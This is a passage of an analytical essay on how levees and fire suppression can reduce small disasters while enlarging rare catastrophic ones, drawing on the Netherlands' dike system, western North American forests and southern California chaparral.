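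The 2013 paper calls the model "an educated hypothesis" and not a tool for predicting events in a particular place. The model produces a history like that of Occhiobello, on the Po in Italy, where levees and population rose together until a levee failed in 1951, and then rose again. But a town could follow the same course because land by the river was valuable, even if nobody forgot the floods. Replying to critics in 2015, Di Baldassarre and colleagues agreed that real memory is much more complicated, since newspapers and campaigners can keep people aware of a risk for years. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which builds a similar model for flood warnings, calls the effect of collective memory on real catastrophes debatable.

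The 2015 version is a better guide to what might help. It compares a society that only moves people out of the floodplain with one that also builds levees. The society without levees loses between 5% and 25% in each flood, while the one with levees has no damage from 1955 until 2048 and then loses around 70%. When people in the model forget more slowly, the society with levees does better. By the same equation, a regular drill that shocked people as much as a small flood would keep them just as aware, though the survey behind the model gives little reason to think official warnings work that well.

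### When a second flood comes soon after the first

If the adaptation effect is real, the second of two similar floods should do less damage. Di Baldassarre and colleagues' clearest example is the Meuse, which had floods of similar size in 1993 and 1995, with much less damage in 1995. They list four other pairs in which the second flood did less reported damage: the Paraná in 1983 and 1992, Prague in 1997 and 2002, Mozambique in 2000 and 2007, and Bangladesh in 1971 and 2007.

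The Meuse pair is the most persuasive because its floods were only two years apart, which left little time for anything else to change. Over the 36 years between the floods in Bangladesh, forecasting and education improved a great deal, and these could have reduced losses even if nobody had learned anything from the 1971 flood. Deaths per flooded square kilometre have fallen across Bangladesh since the 1970s. The five pairs were also chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often a second flood does at least as much damage as the first.

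What people learn from a flood may also outlast their memory of it. The Rhine flooded in the same two years as the Meuse. After the 1993 flood, many households along the Rhine replaced or secured their oil tanks, and oil spills in Cologne fell from 100 to 6. Oil makes flood damage far more expensive to repair, so these changes helped even neighbours who had done nothing. A gas boiler that replaced an oil tank still prevents spills after its owner has stopped thinking about floods. Governments also set up warning systems and change building plans after a disaster. The memory equation doesn't include such improvements, which stay in use for decades even without another flood.

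None of these first floods was obviously a small failure, either, and people may have learned so much from them because they were bad. The pairs support the idea that recent experience reduces losses, but they don't show whether people would have learned the same lessons from a series of minor floods.

There is less evidence that people learn to live somewhere else. *The failed-levee effect* found that American counties with more property damage from floods had more population growth. Floods don't necessarily attract people, since a growing county has more property to lose. A closer look at the part of the Mississippi that flooded in 1993 found no significant relationship. In the raw figures, growth there slowed just after the flood and sped up a decade later, roughly as the model would predict, but a pattern that weak could easily be chance.

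### Do protected households prepare less?

Household surveys test the complacency argument more directly, and their results conflict. The 2018 review by Di Baldassarre and colleagues reports German and French surveys in which households in protected areas had taken more precautions than unprotected households, or were more likely to have flood insurance. The French survey, *Factors of influence on flood damage mitigation behaviour by households*, covered 885 households in three regions. The review attributes the difference in insurance to how the German insurance system works. Insurers may well prefer to sell policies in areas with levees, in which case the difference is weak evidence of how worried households are.

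Authorities also tend to build levees where floods have been bad, so protected households may include many that remember a flood. Köhler and Han find that people who report more floods are more likely to take protective measures. If past floods are why protected households in Germany and France prepare, they might prepare less as time passes since the last flood, and a survey taken at one moment would not show that decline.

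A smaller French survey suggests the opposite. For *The impact of flood management policies on individual adaptation actions*, Richert, Erdlenbruch and Grelot (2019) interviewed 331 people in flood-prone parts of southern France about eleven measures, such as raised floors, pumps and keeping valuables upstairs. After allowing for past floods, home ownership and other differences, they estimated that living behind a dike lowered the probability of having any of these measures by about 45 percentage points. This is a very large effect, given that 77% of all the homes had at least one.

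Much of this effect seems to come from the buildings rather than the attitudes of the people in them. When Richert and colleagues counted only measures that the present household had taken, the dike lowered the probability by 0.12 to 0.16. The rest presumably reflects decisions by builders and earlier occupants, who may have left out a raised floor because the dike made it less worthwhile. That could be a sensible saving, but it leaves the house more vulnerable if the dike fails. Only about 53 of the 331 people lived behind a dike, in at most four municipalities, so local peculiarities could also explain part of the difference.

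Past flood experience mattered about as much as the dike. The probability of having taken a protective measure was 0.15 to 0.17 higher among people who had been through a flood. Richert and colleagues counted anyone whose municipality had flooded, and 40% of these people had seen water only in the streets. This is some of the better evidence in the flood literature that mild floods may encourage people to protect themselves, although the estimate doesn't separate this group from people who lost their furniture. Owning the home had a larger effect than either experience or the dike, at 0.23 to 0.24, probably because tenants have less reason to improve someone else's property and often cannot.

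Expecting compensation seems to have discouraged precautions less than one would expect from moral hazard. France compensates nearly all insured households after an officially declared natural disaster, and their premiums do not depend on how exposed they are. Among people who had suffered serious damage, 27% of the 64 who received compensation later took a precaution, compared with 24% of the 17 who received none. The second group is too small to rule out an effect, but compensation did not stop everyone from preparing.

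People can feel safe and still prepare, which may be why the surveys disagree. In flood-prone villages in north-eastern Italy, informed residents' average agreement was 4.49 out of 5 that protection works make people feel safe, and 3.92 that the works eliminate the possibility of serious damage. The second belief is false and could be dangerous, but whether a resident who holds it goes without a raised floor also depends on rules and insurance. In southern France, the difference between homes behind dikes and other homes was much smaller, or absent, in areas with an official flood prevention plan. These plans map the danger and make some precautions compulsory, so a house there can be prepared for a flood even if its occupants don't expect one.

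## The Netherlands: very high protection that is maintained

The Netherlands is the hardest case for the levee effect to explain. Its present defences stop ordinary floods better than almost any others, and people have built heavily behind them, but the catastrophe that critics of levees warn about has not happened. About a quarter of the country lies below sea level. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. The government responded with the Delta Works, a system of dams, storm surge barriers and stronger dikes that took decades to build. Di Baldassarre and colleagues report that Dutch defences can withstand floods with return periods of 500 to 10,000 years, compared with 100 to 1,000 years in much of Europe, the United States and Australia.

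### Building behind the dikes

De Moel and colleagues' *Development of flood exposure in the Netherlands* (2011) found that the urban area exposed to flooding from the sea or the main rivers grew about sixfold in the twentieth century and may double in the twenty-first. Much of that growth would probably have happened without the defences, since Dutch towns expanded on high ground too. The share of all urban land that lies in flood-prone areas better indicates the defences' effect. It dropped substantially after 1953, then rose from about 27% to about 31% as the Dutch built the Delta Works and other defences. If it had stayed at 27%, there would now be about 13% less urban land in flood-prone areas.

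Even after this rise, towns are not concentrated on the dangerous land. According to ClimateChangePost's *Coastal floods*, the flood-prone zone contains 34% of the country's land, 31% of its urban area and 35% of its people, which is roughly what one would expect if builders ignored floods. Without dikes, however, much of this land would regularly be under water, so nearly everything on it is there because of protection.

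The worst possible loss has therefore grown a great deal. ClimateChangePost's *Flood exposure in the Netherlands during the 20th and 21st century* (2013) reports that potential flood damage was 16 times higher in 2000 than in 1900. But the economy grew even more, and the country's capacity to cope with a catastrophic loss almost doubled. Actual losses have been far smaller. No flood since 1953 has killed more than a few people, and the Meuse floods of 1993 and 1995 did much less damage. Di Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that new building offset only part of the fall in risk from stronger defences, so on these estimates the expected loss still fell.

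### Hallegatte's case for accepting larger losses

Hallegatte (2017), in *A Normative Exploration of the Link Between Development, Economic Growth*, argues that a well-run country should expect its disasters to become rarer and larger as it gets richer. The argument by Hallegatte, an economist at the World Bank, has five main premises:

1. Safe land cannot fully replace some land that floods. A port has to be by the water, and other businesses gain from being near the port, its workers and its roads.
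2. Protection makes floods rarer but does not reduce the damage when one gets through.
3. Each further cut in the chance of a flood costs more than the last, while the cost of a dike does not depend on how much stands behind it. Hallegatte gives the Netherlands as an example of a place where investment makes a fixed protected area denser.
4. Whoever decides what to build knows the odds and pays for the losses, so there is no moral hazard.
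5. Insurance, public aid and borrowing spread the losses widely enough that the country can judge its choices by expected loss.

The mathematics is short. Let R be the property at risk, X the share of it that a flood destroys, and p the yearly chance of a flood. The expected loss is pXR. Suppose that reducing the chance to p costs ξp^(−ν) a year, apart from fixed costs, where ξ and ν are constants that describe how expensive protection is. The total of the two is lowest when

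p = (νξ / XR)^(1/(1+ν))

More property at risk therefore justifies a lower chance of flooding. Hallegatte estimates ν at 1.66 from the cost of defending New Orleans. At that value, if the property at risk doubles, it is worth cutting the chance of a flood by 23%. Each flood then destroys twice as much, and the expected loss and the cost of protection both rise by 54%. Per euro of property, though, both are 23% lower than before. A country's worst and average losses could therefore both rise even if it has made no mistake.

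This is a good argument against treating larger disasters as proof of bad policy. It does not show that any particular country has built the right amount, and Hallegatte says so. The gain from building on risky land may also be modest. In the New Orleans calculation, building there raises annual growth from 2.1% to 2.2%. That calculation assumes that evacuation saves everybody, which did not happen in Katrina.

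### Upkeep that cannot stop

In the model, the country buys the right amount of protection every year. A real country may fall behind after people have already settled behind the dikes. The sea off the Dutch coast is rising by about 3 mm a year and the ground is sinking by up to 8 mm a year, so in the worst places a dike that nobody raises could lose about a metre of effective height in a century. Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe a lock-in, in which protection encourages building, which then justifies more protection. Hallegatte models the same feedback but treats it as good management. It becomes a trap if the country later cannot or will not pay for protection, because the houses will still be there.

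Dutch water managers are behind on improving the country's flood defences. The Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport's national assessment, *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), found that 62% of the 237 stretches of primary defence fell short of the legal standard at the end of 2022, and that 26% urgently needed improvement. These figures make the defences look worse than they are. The weakest point in a stretch determines the grade for all of it, and the standards, which came into force only in 2017, have to be met by 2050. More exact calculations also often show that a defence is stronger than engineers thought.

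Many dikes still need strengthening. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Deltaprogramma* (2023) estimated that the work would cost about €24bn by 2050, with a 70% chance that the true figure lies between €15.7bn and €32.9bn. The agreed budget was €12.6bn. By January 2026, 230 km of the 1,400 km of dike that needed strengthening met the standard, according to the ministry's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026). That took ten years, so finishing by 2050 would mean working about twice as fast.

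The country can afford this. The ministry counts about 9 million people and 70% of GDP in the area that could flood, and €24bn spread over 27 years is roughly a thousandth of what that area earns. Flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation together cost much more, just over €11bn a year, or about 1% of GDP. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, reports that Co Verdaas, the official who oversees the national water programme, wants at least 2% and expects some damage from climate change even then. Deltaprogramma (2026), the programme's latest plan, calls for preparing for the storm surge barriers to reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century. It also calls for reserving land beside all the large waters for future dikes, which would at least keep new buildings out of their way.

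### Unequal losses and uncertain odds

Hallegatte's argument depends on sharing the losses. Otherwise, a household can lose everything in a flood while others profit from developing the land. Di Baldassarre and colleagues point out that societies often share the costs and benefits of protection unfairly, and that higher levees upstream can shift the risk downstream. A national average would hide both problems.

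The odds are also uncertain. Records for Dutch rivers cover far less than 10,000 years, so engineers have to extrapolate from them. Until 2017, the legal standard specified the extreme water level that a dike had to withstand, which is different from the chance of a flood. A dike can fail at a lower level if, for example, water seeps underneath it and carries sand away. *Flood Risks and Safety in the Netherlands (Floris)* calculated the chance of flooding for 16 dike rings, which are areas enclosed by defences or high ground. The results ranged from 1 in 2,500 a year in South Holland, where the old standard was 1 in 10,000, to more than 1 in 100 in parts of the river region. The study warned against treating these as absolute values. But if the South Holland figure was about right, anyone who took the standard for the chance of a flood was underestimating that chance by a factor of four.

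The long quiet period since 1953 is good evidence that the Dutch defences stop ordinary floods, but weak evidence that they protect against extreme ones as well as the government intended. A place with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of flooding has a 99% chance of going seventy years without a flood, but a place with a 1-in-250 yearly chance still has about a 76% chance.

### Standards that depend on what stands behind each dike

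Di Baldassarre and colleagues accept that planners often allow for growth behind dikes, but note that in some places growth exceeds the original plans. The Dutch population and economy had outgrown the older standards by 2017, which is one reason some of the new standards are stricter.

Each stretch of dike now has its own standard, and the starting point is the same for everyone. Nobody behind a primary defence should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000:

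yearly chance of a flood × chance of dying if it comes ≤ 1/100,000

Suppose half the people in an area could leave before a flood, and the flood would kill 2% of those who stayed. Each person's chance of dying in the flood is then 1%, so the yearly chance of a flood can be at most 1 in 1,000. If three-quarters could leave, the limit would be 1 in 500. The government sets a stricter standard where a flood would do great economic damage, kill many people at once or knock out infrastructure that the whole country needs. The system gives people a more equal chance of surviving, but it still protects expensive property better than cheap property.

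The standards already allow for expected growth in population and wealth up to 2050, and the government reviews them every twelve years. A review can also lower them. In January 2026 the minister proposed changing two stretches along the river Waal from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000, and two on the island of Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Newer studies suggested that more people could evacuate in time, or that a flood would kill fewer people, than engineers had assumed. Officials in the north wanted a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (2014) had found that many coastal standards seemed relatively high, while those along the Rhine and Meuse should rise. It did not support the general tenfold increase that a government committee had recommended in 2008. So lock-in does not keep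 raising every dike, but none of these reductions came from moving people off low land.

The system does little to discourage new building. The state and the regional water boards split the cost of dike strengthening equally, so a municipality that approves houses on low ground does not pay directly for the stronger dike those houses may later justify. Official policy also calls for safer land use and better emergency planning in case a dike fails, but the Netherlands Court of Audit (2023) found that authorities rarely used these measures. They quickly rejected changes to land use, did not consider crisis measures, and reinforced the dike instead. According to a survey that Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite, Dutch residents are mostly unaware of how well protected they are.

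### Room for the River

Higher dikes can raise the river itself. After the high water of 1993 and 1995, engineers in the Room for the River programme moved dikes back, dug side channels and lowered floodplains so that the same flow would pass at a lower level. A lower river is less likely to top a dike, and if the dike breaks, less water comes through. Some farms and houses had to move, which a higher dike might have avoided.

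The programme mainly made up for dikes that were too low. Later research showed that many were also too weak, so the ministry still has a long list of repairs along the rivers. Projects that made room for water sometimes also allowed housing beside it. The Reevediep, a flood channel that protects the city of Kampen, has space for a housing district on its new dikes, as the cover of Deltaprogramma's 2026 plan shows. The government is now preparing a second programme and has not yet decided how much more space the rivers need.

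### When stopping small floods has worked

Stopping small floods has worked in the Netherlands partly because the protected land produces far more income than its defences cost. A thinly populated floodplain could not support the same spending, and letting it flood might be better. The Netherlands is also rich enough to recover from a loss that would ruin a single town, provided that the whole country shares the loss.

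Dutch water managers also look for weaknesses without waiting for a flood. The law requires them to assess every primary defence at least once every twelve years, and an inspectorate checks that they followed the rules and publishes the results. These assessments found that 62% of stretches fell short. In New Orleans, Congress got no formal warning of the shortfall. Inspection can reveal some of the weaknesses in a dike that small floods would otherwise expose. But it gives households no practice at coping with water, and the Court of Audit's findings suggest that the authorities have done little to make up for that.

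The hazard has also changed slowly enough for this system to keep up. Sea level and land level change by millimetres a year, so a dike that narrowly fails one assessment is usually only a little worse at the next. Strengthening a dike can still take many years, and the work is already behind schedule. If the hazard changed much faster, a review every twelve years would come too late.

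## Fire suppression in the forests of western North America

The fire suppression paradox differs from the levee effect in that the hazard itself grows. In a dry pine forest, putting out a fire leaves behind the needles, branches and young trees it would have burned, and these fuel the next fire. The evidence for the paradox is strong in forests that used to burn every few years but weak in some other western landscapes, including the brush-covered hills around Los Angeles.

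### What frequent fires did

Ponderosa pine, which dominates many of the dry western forests, has thick bark and, once mature, few branches near the ground. A fire in the grass beneath it usually scorches the trunk and moves on, killing seedlings and burning dead wood. The surviving tree keeps a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's rings.

Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, studied 1,240 fire-scarred trees at 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of northern New Mexico. They counted 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899, each scarring at least a tenth of the sites. The median gap between these fires was three years and the longest was twelve. After 1899 the mountains went 78 years without a significant fire.

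Without fire, needles and dead branches pile up on the ground. Young trees become ladder fuel, which carries flames up to the branches of the old trees, and the canopy closes until fire can spread from crown to crown. Hagmann, Hessburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for widespread changes in the structure, composition, and fire regimes*, add that earlier fires left gaps that limited the spread of later ones. Their review describes simulations of the interior Columbia basin in the north-western United States, calibrated against old aerial photographs. In these simulations, the area likely to burn mildly had shrunk by 53% by the late twentieth century, and the area likely to burn severely had nearly doubled.

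Fire severity means how much of the vegetation a fire changes or kills, regardless of the fire's size. In the Jemez Mountains, severe fire has removed the forest from about 61,000 of 240,000 hectares since 1995, mostly in the Las Conchas Fire of 2011. Pine and fir seeds rarely travel more than 100 metres from a living parent tree, so the middle of a large severe burn tends to become shrubs and grass. Wion and colleagues project that if severe fires continue at the recent rate, about half of today's dry conifer forest will remain in 2055.

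They also tested whether fires like these could have happened before 1900. They placed severe patches of modern size at random on the map hundreds of times and counted how many scar sites burned. The patches destroyed 38% of the sites on average in any 30-year period, and every arrangement destroyed at least one. The test is limited because researchers can only sample trees that survived, so a grove that a severe fire wiped out in 1700 would not be among the 110 sites. But the sites are spread across the whole range, and a burn as large as Las Conchas should have left a noticeable gap in the record.

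### Sheep, loggers and the 10 a.m. rule

Fuel began to build up in these forests before governments had organised crews to fight fires. In *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America*, Swetnam, Farella and colleagues (2016) combined records from more than 800 sites and found that fires became much rarer in the late nineteenth century. Railways had brought huge herds of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that carried fire between trees. Loggers then cut many of the large, fire-resistant pines, and thickets of small trees replaced them.

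Settlers and governments also ended Indigenous burning. Between about 1300 and 1640, some 5,000 to 8,000 Jemez people lived in the forests of the Jemez Mountains, about as densely as people live today in suburbs at the edge of wildland. They lit many small fires and gathered wood. Swetnam and colleagues found that widespread fires were less common in that period than in the eighteenth century, after most of the residents had gone. So people can live in a dry forest for centuries without putting out every fire or suffering catastrophic ones, although cutting so much firewood also helped the Jemez prevent large fires.

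Fuel builds up the same way whether sheep or fire crews remove the fire. But given this history, firefighting is not to blame for all of today's fuel. Crews kept fire out of forests that had already stopped burning, and many of those forests would probably have thickened for some decades even without firefighting.

The US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, adopted its fire suppression policy after the fires of August 1910. Those fires burned millions of acres in the Northern Rockies and killed more than 90 people, 78 of them firefighters, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*. Congress doubled the agency's budget the next year. Ferdinand Silcox, who had fought the 1910 fires, became head of the Forest Service in 1933. According to the magazine Distillations, he was convinced that crews had to put out fires before they grew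 large enough to do real damage. In 1935 this became the 10 a.m. rule, under which crews were to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported.

For a long time the rule looked cheap. An editor's note to Loveridge's *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (1944) puts the cost of fire control in the national forests at $7.35 million for 1943, under four cents an acre. Only a fifth of that went on fighting fires, compared with more than half in some other years. These accounts did not include the fuel that crews left unburned by putting fires out.

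The Forest Service began letting some fires burn in 1971, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026). In *Slow Awakening* (2018), Arno dates the main change to the late 1970s and credits it to the growth of fire ecology. In practice the change was limited. Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, told the Tribune's reporters that the agency still extinguishes more than 95% of the fires in its forests. Johanna Nosal, a former Forest Service forester, recalled that nearly every administration had at least one year when it refused to let any fire burn.

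### Full suppression in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy has recently moved back towards putting out every fire. In September 2025 the Department of the Interior's *Departments of Interior and Agriculture Announce Wildland Fire Service Plan* (2025) set out a new agency, the US Wildland Fire Service, which took over the fire crews of four Interior agencies the following January. Richards (2026) reported in *Burgum's wildfire mandate* that on 8 April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told officials to start the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy". Three weeks later, the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) applied full suppression to every unplanned fire in the national forests.

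Critics say this revives the 10 a.m. rule. Tom Schultz, the Forest Service chief, denies it, and the policies do differ. The new policy sets no deadline, and it lets crews hold a line away from the flames where a direct attack would be dangerous. The Forest Service also still has the authority to manage some fires for the forest's benefit, and both departments still support prescribed fire, which crews light deliberately under chosen conditions.

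In 2025 the national forests had their highest number of fire starts since 2016, but the area burned was only a little over half the ten-year average. The 2026 season was much worse. By late August seven people had died fighting fires in Colorado, Utah and Oregon, and some requests for crews and engines were going unanswered. Neither season is strong evidence for or against the paradox, because one year of suppression adds very little to the fuel that has built up over a century. Even several good years in a row under full suppression would not be evidence against it, since the theory predicts that the damage comes later.

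### Less fire and worse fire

*A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,800 fire-scar sites in the United States and Canada with maps of modern fires. Far less of this forest burned in 1984–2022 than before 1880. A press release from CIRES, which helped lead the work, puts modern burning at about 20% of the earlier level (*Fewer forest fires burn in North America today than in the past*, 2025). Even in 2020, a record year for burning, only 6% of the sites burned, which was the historical average. In 1748, 29% burned.

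If 6% of sites burn in a typical year, a site burns about once every 17 years. At a fifth of that rate, it burns about once every 83 years, which is long enough for a seedling to grow into a tree that can carry a surface fire into the canopy.

Fire scars come from trees that lived, so they cannot measure how many trees modern fires kill. For that, Parks and colleagues point to other research, which finds unprecedented severity in many forests. One study in the review by Hagmann and colleagues covers forests in Oregon and Washington that used to have frequent, mild fires. Between 1984 and 2015, 36% of the area that burned there burned severely, compared with an expected 6–9% in the past. Applying those shares and the continental burning rates to an imaginary forest of 100,000 hectares gives the following:

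| Period | Burned per year | Share burned severely | Severely burned per year | Burned less severely per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | 6,000 ha | 6–9% | 360–540 ha | about 5,500 ha |
| 1984–2022 | 1,200 ha | 36% | about 430 ha | about 770 ha |

Fire kills about as much forest each year as before, although only a fifth as much burns. Nearly all of the decline is in mild fire. These figures combine a continental average with a regional one, so they only illustrate how fire can become less widespread but more severe. They also average over a steep rise in the area burned severely in western US forests, which grew about eightfold between 1985 and 2017.

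A forest's recovery also depends on how the dead trees are distributed. Severely burned patches in the old Jemez forest were generally smaller than 300 hectares, and trees at the edge could reseed much of a small patch. The Las Conchas Fire severely burned more than 43,000 hectares. A forest may therefore recover from losing trees in many small patches but fail to recover from losing the same number in a single large one.

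The pattern in recent decades is similar if we count fires instead of hectares. Dix (2026), in *Study finds fewer — but more destructive — fires in the West*, reports that the West had 31% fewer wildfires in 2007–2020 than in 1992–2006, but that fires became more destructive. The increase in destructiveness is weaker evidence about fuel, because the damage also depends on how many houses are in a fire's way.

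### Separating fuel from warming

Fuel had been building up since about 1900, but the area burned in dry western forests only began to rise steadily in the mid-1980s, so fuel alone cannot explain when the severe fires came. *Wildfire, Smoke Exposure, Human Health, and Environmental Justice Need to be Integrated into Forest Restoration and Management* attributes part of the rise to warmer and longer fire seasons, less winter precipitation and earlier snowmelt. To isolate the effect of fuel, researchers therefore need comparisons in which the climate is similar but the fuel is different.

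Some evidence on the effects of suppression comes from forests where fires continued. *Contrasting Spatial Patterns in Active-Fire and Fire-Suppressed Mediterranean Climate Old-Growth Mixed Conifer Forests* compares two such pine forests in north-western Mexico with two in California's southern Sierra Nevada, where fires were suppressed. The Californian forests had more small trees and more of their trees in large clumps. Hagmann and colleagues report that forests with intact fire regimes went through the same climate swings in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries without thickening in this way or having the same increase in severe disturbances. There are few such forests, and they may differ from the Californian ones in soil or rainfall. But Baja California also allows a comparison of the same forest before and after suppression. Mexico later began suppressing fires there, and over the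 next thirty years the severely burned patches grew larger, although most fires were still mild.

Researchers compared places that burned in extreme weather during the Las Conchas Fire. Some had also burned in recent decades, in wildfires or prescribed fires, while others had not burned for over a century. The places without a recent fire overwhelmingly lost their forest. Since the weather was extreme in both groups, fuel is the most likely reason for the difference, although land managers may have chosen easier ground for the prescribed fires.

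Fuel and warming also worsen each other's effects, as weak floodwalls and extra houses did in New Orleans. In the Pinaleño Mountains of Arizona, fire once needed an extreme drought to spread into the wetter forest, but with today's fuel it can spread there without one.

A minority of researchers doubt that fires have become unusually severe. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine and Mixed-Conifer Forests of Western North America* found little evidence that severity had increased, and related work used nineteenth-century land surveys to argue that the old forests were denser than most ecologists believe. When other researchers tested the survey method on modern stands where the number of trees was known, it overestimated density by 24% to 667%. Hagmann and colleagues consider this nearly decisive. Several of them had written the rebuttals they were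 reviewing, but the result of a test against counted trees doesn't depend much on who runs it.

The dissenters' argument that the change varies by place has stronger support. Claims Journal (2014) reported a study of 2,000 square miles of forest on Colorado's Front Range, which found that only 16% had shifted from mild fires to more severe ones. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically in Dry-Forest Landscapes of the Western USA?* (2015) lists earlier studies that found more severe burning in Arizona, New Mexico and the southern Rockies but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. These studies do not cover the last decade of fires. Even so, the case for the paradox is stronger in the dry Southwest than across the West as a whole.

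### Where the paradox fails

High in the mountains, forests of spruce, fir and lodgepole pine naturally burn in severe fires every one to several centuries. If such a forest burns every 200 years, a century of perfect firefighting would prevent half a fire on average. In the Jemez Mountains, by contrast, Wion and colleagues estimate that 20 large fires that would normally have burned between 1900 and 1976 did not. Most of the fuel in the high forest would be there even without firefighting, and its trees can recover from severe fire if the climate allows. However, Hagmann and colleagues warn that fires may now spread up into these forests more often from the thicker woods below.

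Chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California, also naturally burns severely. *Climate change and California's terrestrial biodiversity* gives an average of 40 to 90 years between fires, compared with 5 to 15 years in the state's lower pine and oak woods. Ecologists have argued for four decades about whether suppression has made chaparral fires larger.

In 1983 Richard Minnich compared southern California with Baja California, across the Mexican border, where crews fought fewer fires. He concluded that suppression had given California fewer fires, but larger and fiercer ones that crews could not control in severe weather. He reasoned that many small fires leave a patchwork of old and young brush, and a fire tends to die out when it reaches young brush with little to burn. Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais replied in 1999 with a longer record covering far more of California's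 brushland. They found that suppression had not led to more large fires.

Hai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) review both studies in *How Does Fire Suppression Alter the Wildfire Regime?* They note that Minnich compared figures without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A border can also separate areas with different winds and land uses. The same statistical criticism applies to work by Max Moritz that supports Keeley's side. According to *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes in Mediterranean Landscapes*, Moritz found that suppression in California's shrublands had changed small fires much more than large ones.

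The dispute is over whether young brush stops a fire, and the answer seems to depend on the wind. *Evidence of increasing wildfire damage with decreasing property price in Southern California fires* distinguishes fires driven by the Santa Ana wind from slower fires at other times. The Santa Ana is strong and dry, and blows mostly between October and April. Each kind of fire burns about half the total area. The slower fires are sensitive to the age of the fuel, so Minnich's patchwork may well limit them. The Santa Ana fires do most of the damage to property, and young brush has not reliably stopped them. In October 2003, about 300,000 hectares of southern California burned within a week. Four years later, many of the same areas burned again, according to *Remote Sensing Analysis of Vegetation Recovery following Short-Interval Fires in Southern California Shrublands*. Keeley's side therefore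 has the stronger argument about the Santa Ana fires, which are the ones people there fear most.

Santa Ana winds also drove the January 2025 fires that destroyed thousands of homes in the Los Angeles area. CU Boulder (2025) lists them among recent extreme fires that burned into cities. These fires fit Keeley's account, but a single outbreak cannot show how the same hills would have burned under another firefighting policy. The loss also depended on how many homes stood near the brush, just as flood losses depend on how much is built behind a levee.

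Hai and colleagues reviewed 37 studies from around the world to test whether the paradox holds generally. Of the 50 areas those studies covered, 19 supported the paradox, 20 did not, and the rest lacked the data to tell. Of the studies themselves, 11 supported it and 18 did not. The paradox appeared more often where fuel, rather than weather, limits fire, which fits the contrast between dry pine forest and chaparral. It also appeared more often in studies spanning more than a century. Fuel takes decades to build up, so short studies could easily miss the paradox. But most of the very long studies were simulations, and their results depend partly on how fast the modellers assumed fuel would build up.

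### Burning on purpose

Letting every fire burn would not undo the build-up of fuel. In a simulation of California's Sierra National Forest that Hai and colleagues reviewed, ending suppression led to many more large fires and made them bigger. The fuel is already in the forest, just as the houses would still be on the floodplain if a town removed its levee.

The usual remedy is to bring back mild fire, either by lighting prescribed fires or by managing wildfires, which means letting them burn under supervision while the weather is favourable. The Las Conchas comparison is some of the best evidence that this works, because the earlier fires seem to have protected the forest even in extreme weather. In simulations of sites in the United States, France and Spain, about as much land burned in total with prescribed burning as with suppression, but the fires were less intense. In the simulations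 in *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests*, letting some fires burn in mild weather reduced the area that later burned in extreme weather. The benefit had limits, partly because it depended on how much fuel the mild fires happened to reach.

Deliberate burning suits only some landscapes. Chaparral that burns again after only a few years may not recover, and other vegetation can replace it. Burning chaparral often enough to keep the fuel low could therefore destroy it, and might still not stop a fire driven by Santa Ana winds.

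Some prescribed fires also escape. In May 2000 the National Park Service lit one at the edge of the Jemez Mountains that became the Cerro Grande Fire. It burned into Los Alamos, destroyed more than 200 homes and caused about $1bn in losses. In 2022 a Forest Service burn elsewhere in New Mexico escaped and merged with a second fire, which had started from wood piles that crews had burned that winter. The combined fire burned more than 340,000 acres and was the largest in the state's recorded history. Congress set aside nearly $4bn that year to compensate the victims, and the Forest Service stopped prescribed burning nationwide for about three months.

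Most of the several thousand burns that the Forest Service lights each year stay within their planned boundaries, so these disasters do not show that burning does more harm than good. But the harm from burning, like the harm from levees, comes mainly from rare large failures, and any comparison with suppression has to include them. Officials also have a reason to burn too little, because they can expect blame for a burn that escapes but seldom for a severe wildfire that an earlier burn might have prevented.

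The larger difficulty is the amount of land. Nosal told The Nevada Independent, one of the newsrooms in the joint investigation, that prescribed fire alone will never cover the acres that need to burn every year, which leaves much of that land to managed wildfire. The 2026 policy keeps prescribed fire but rules out managed wildfire for the season. Schultz defends this as a response to an unusually dangerous summer, when letting a fire run could indeed be reckless. In a mild year, the same rule would require crews to put out the fires that are safest to leave alone.

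## Which fires escape: a simulation of suppression

Putting out mild fires makes the remaining fires worse on average, even if no extra fuel builds up. Crews can usually stop a fire creeping through grass on a cool day, but they can do little about one running through the treetops in a high wind, so the fires that still burn are disproportionately extreme. This effect, called the suppression bias, is separate from the fire suppression paradox, which depends on fuel accumulating over decades.

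Suppose 100 fires start in a year, of which 90 would be mild and 10 severe. Crews stop 95% of the mild fires and 10% of the severe ones. That leaves 4.5 mild fires and 9 severe ones, so the severe share rises from 10% to 67%, even though crews stopped one severe fire.

| What crews stop | Mild fires left | Severe fires left | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 95% of mild, 10% of severe | 4.5 | 9 | 67% |
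| 99% of mild, 10% of severe | 0.9 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% of mild, 50% of severe | 81 | 5 | 6% |

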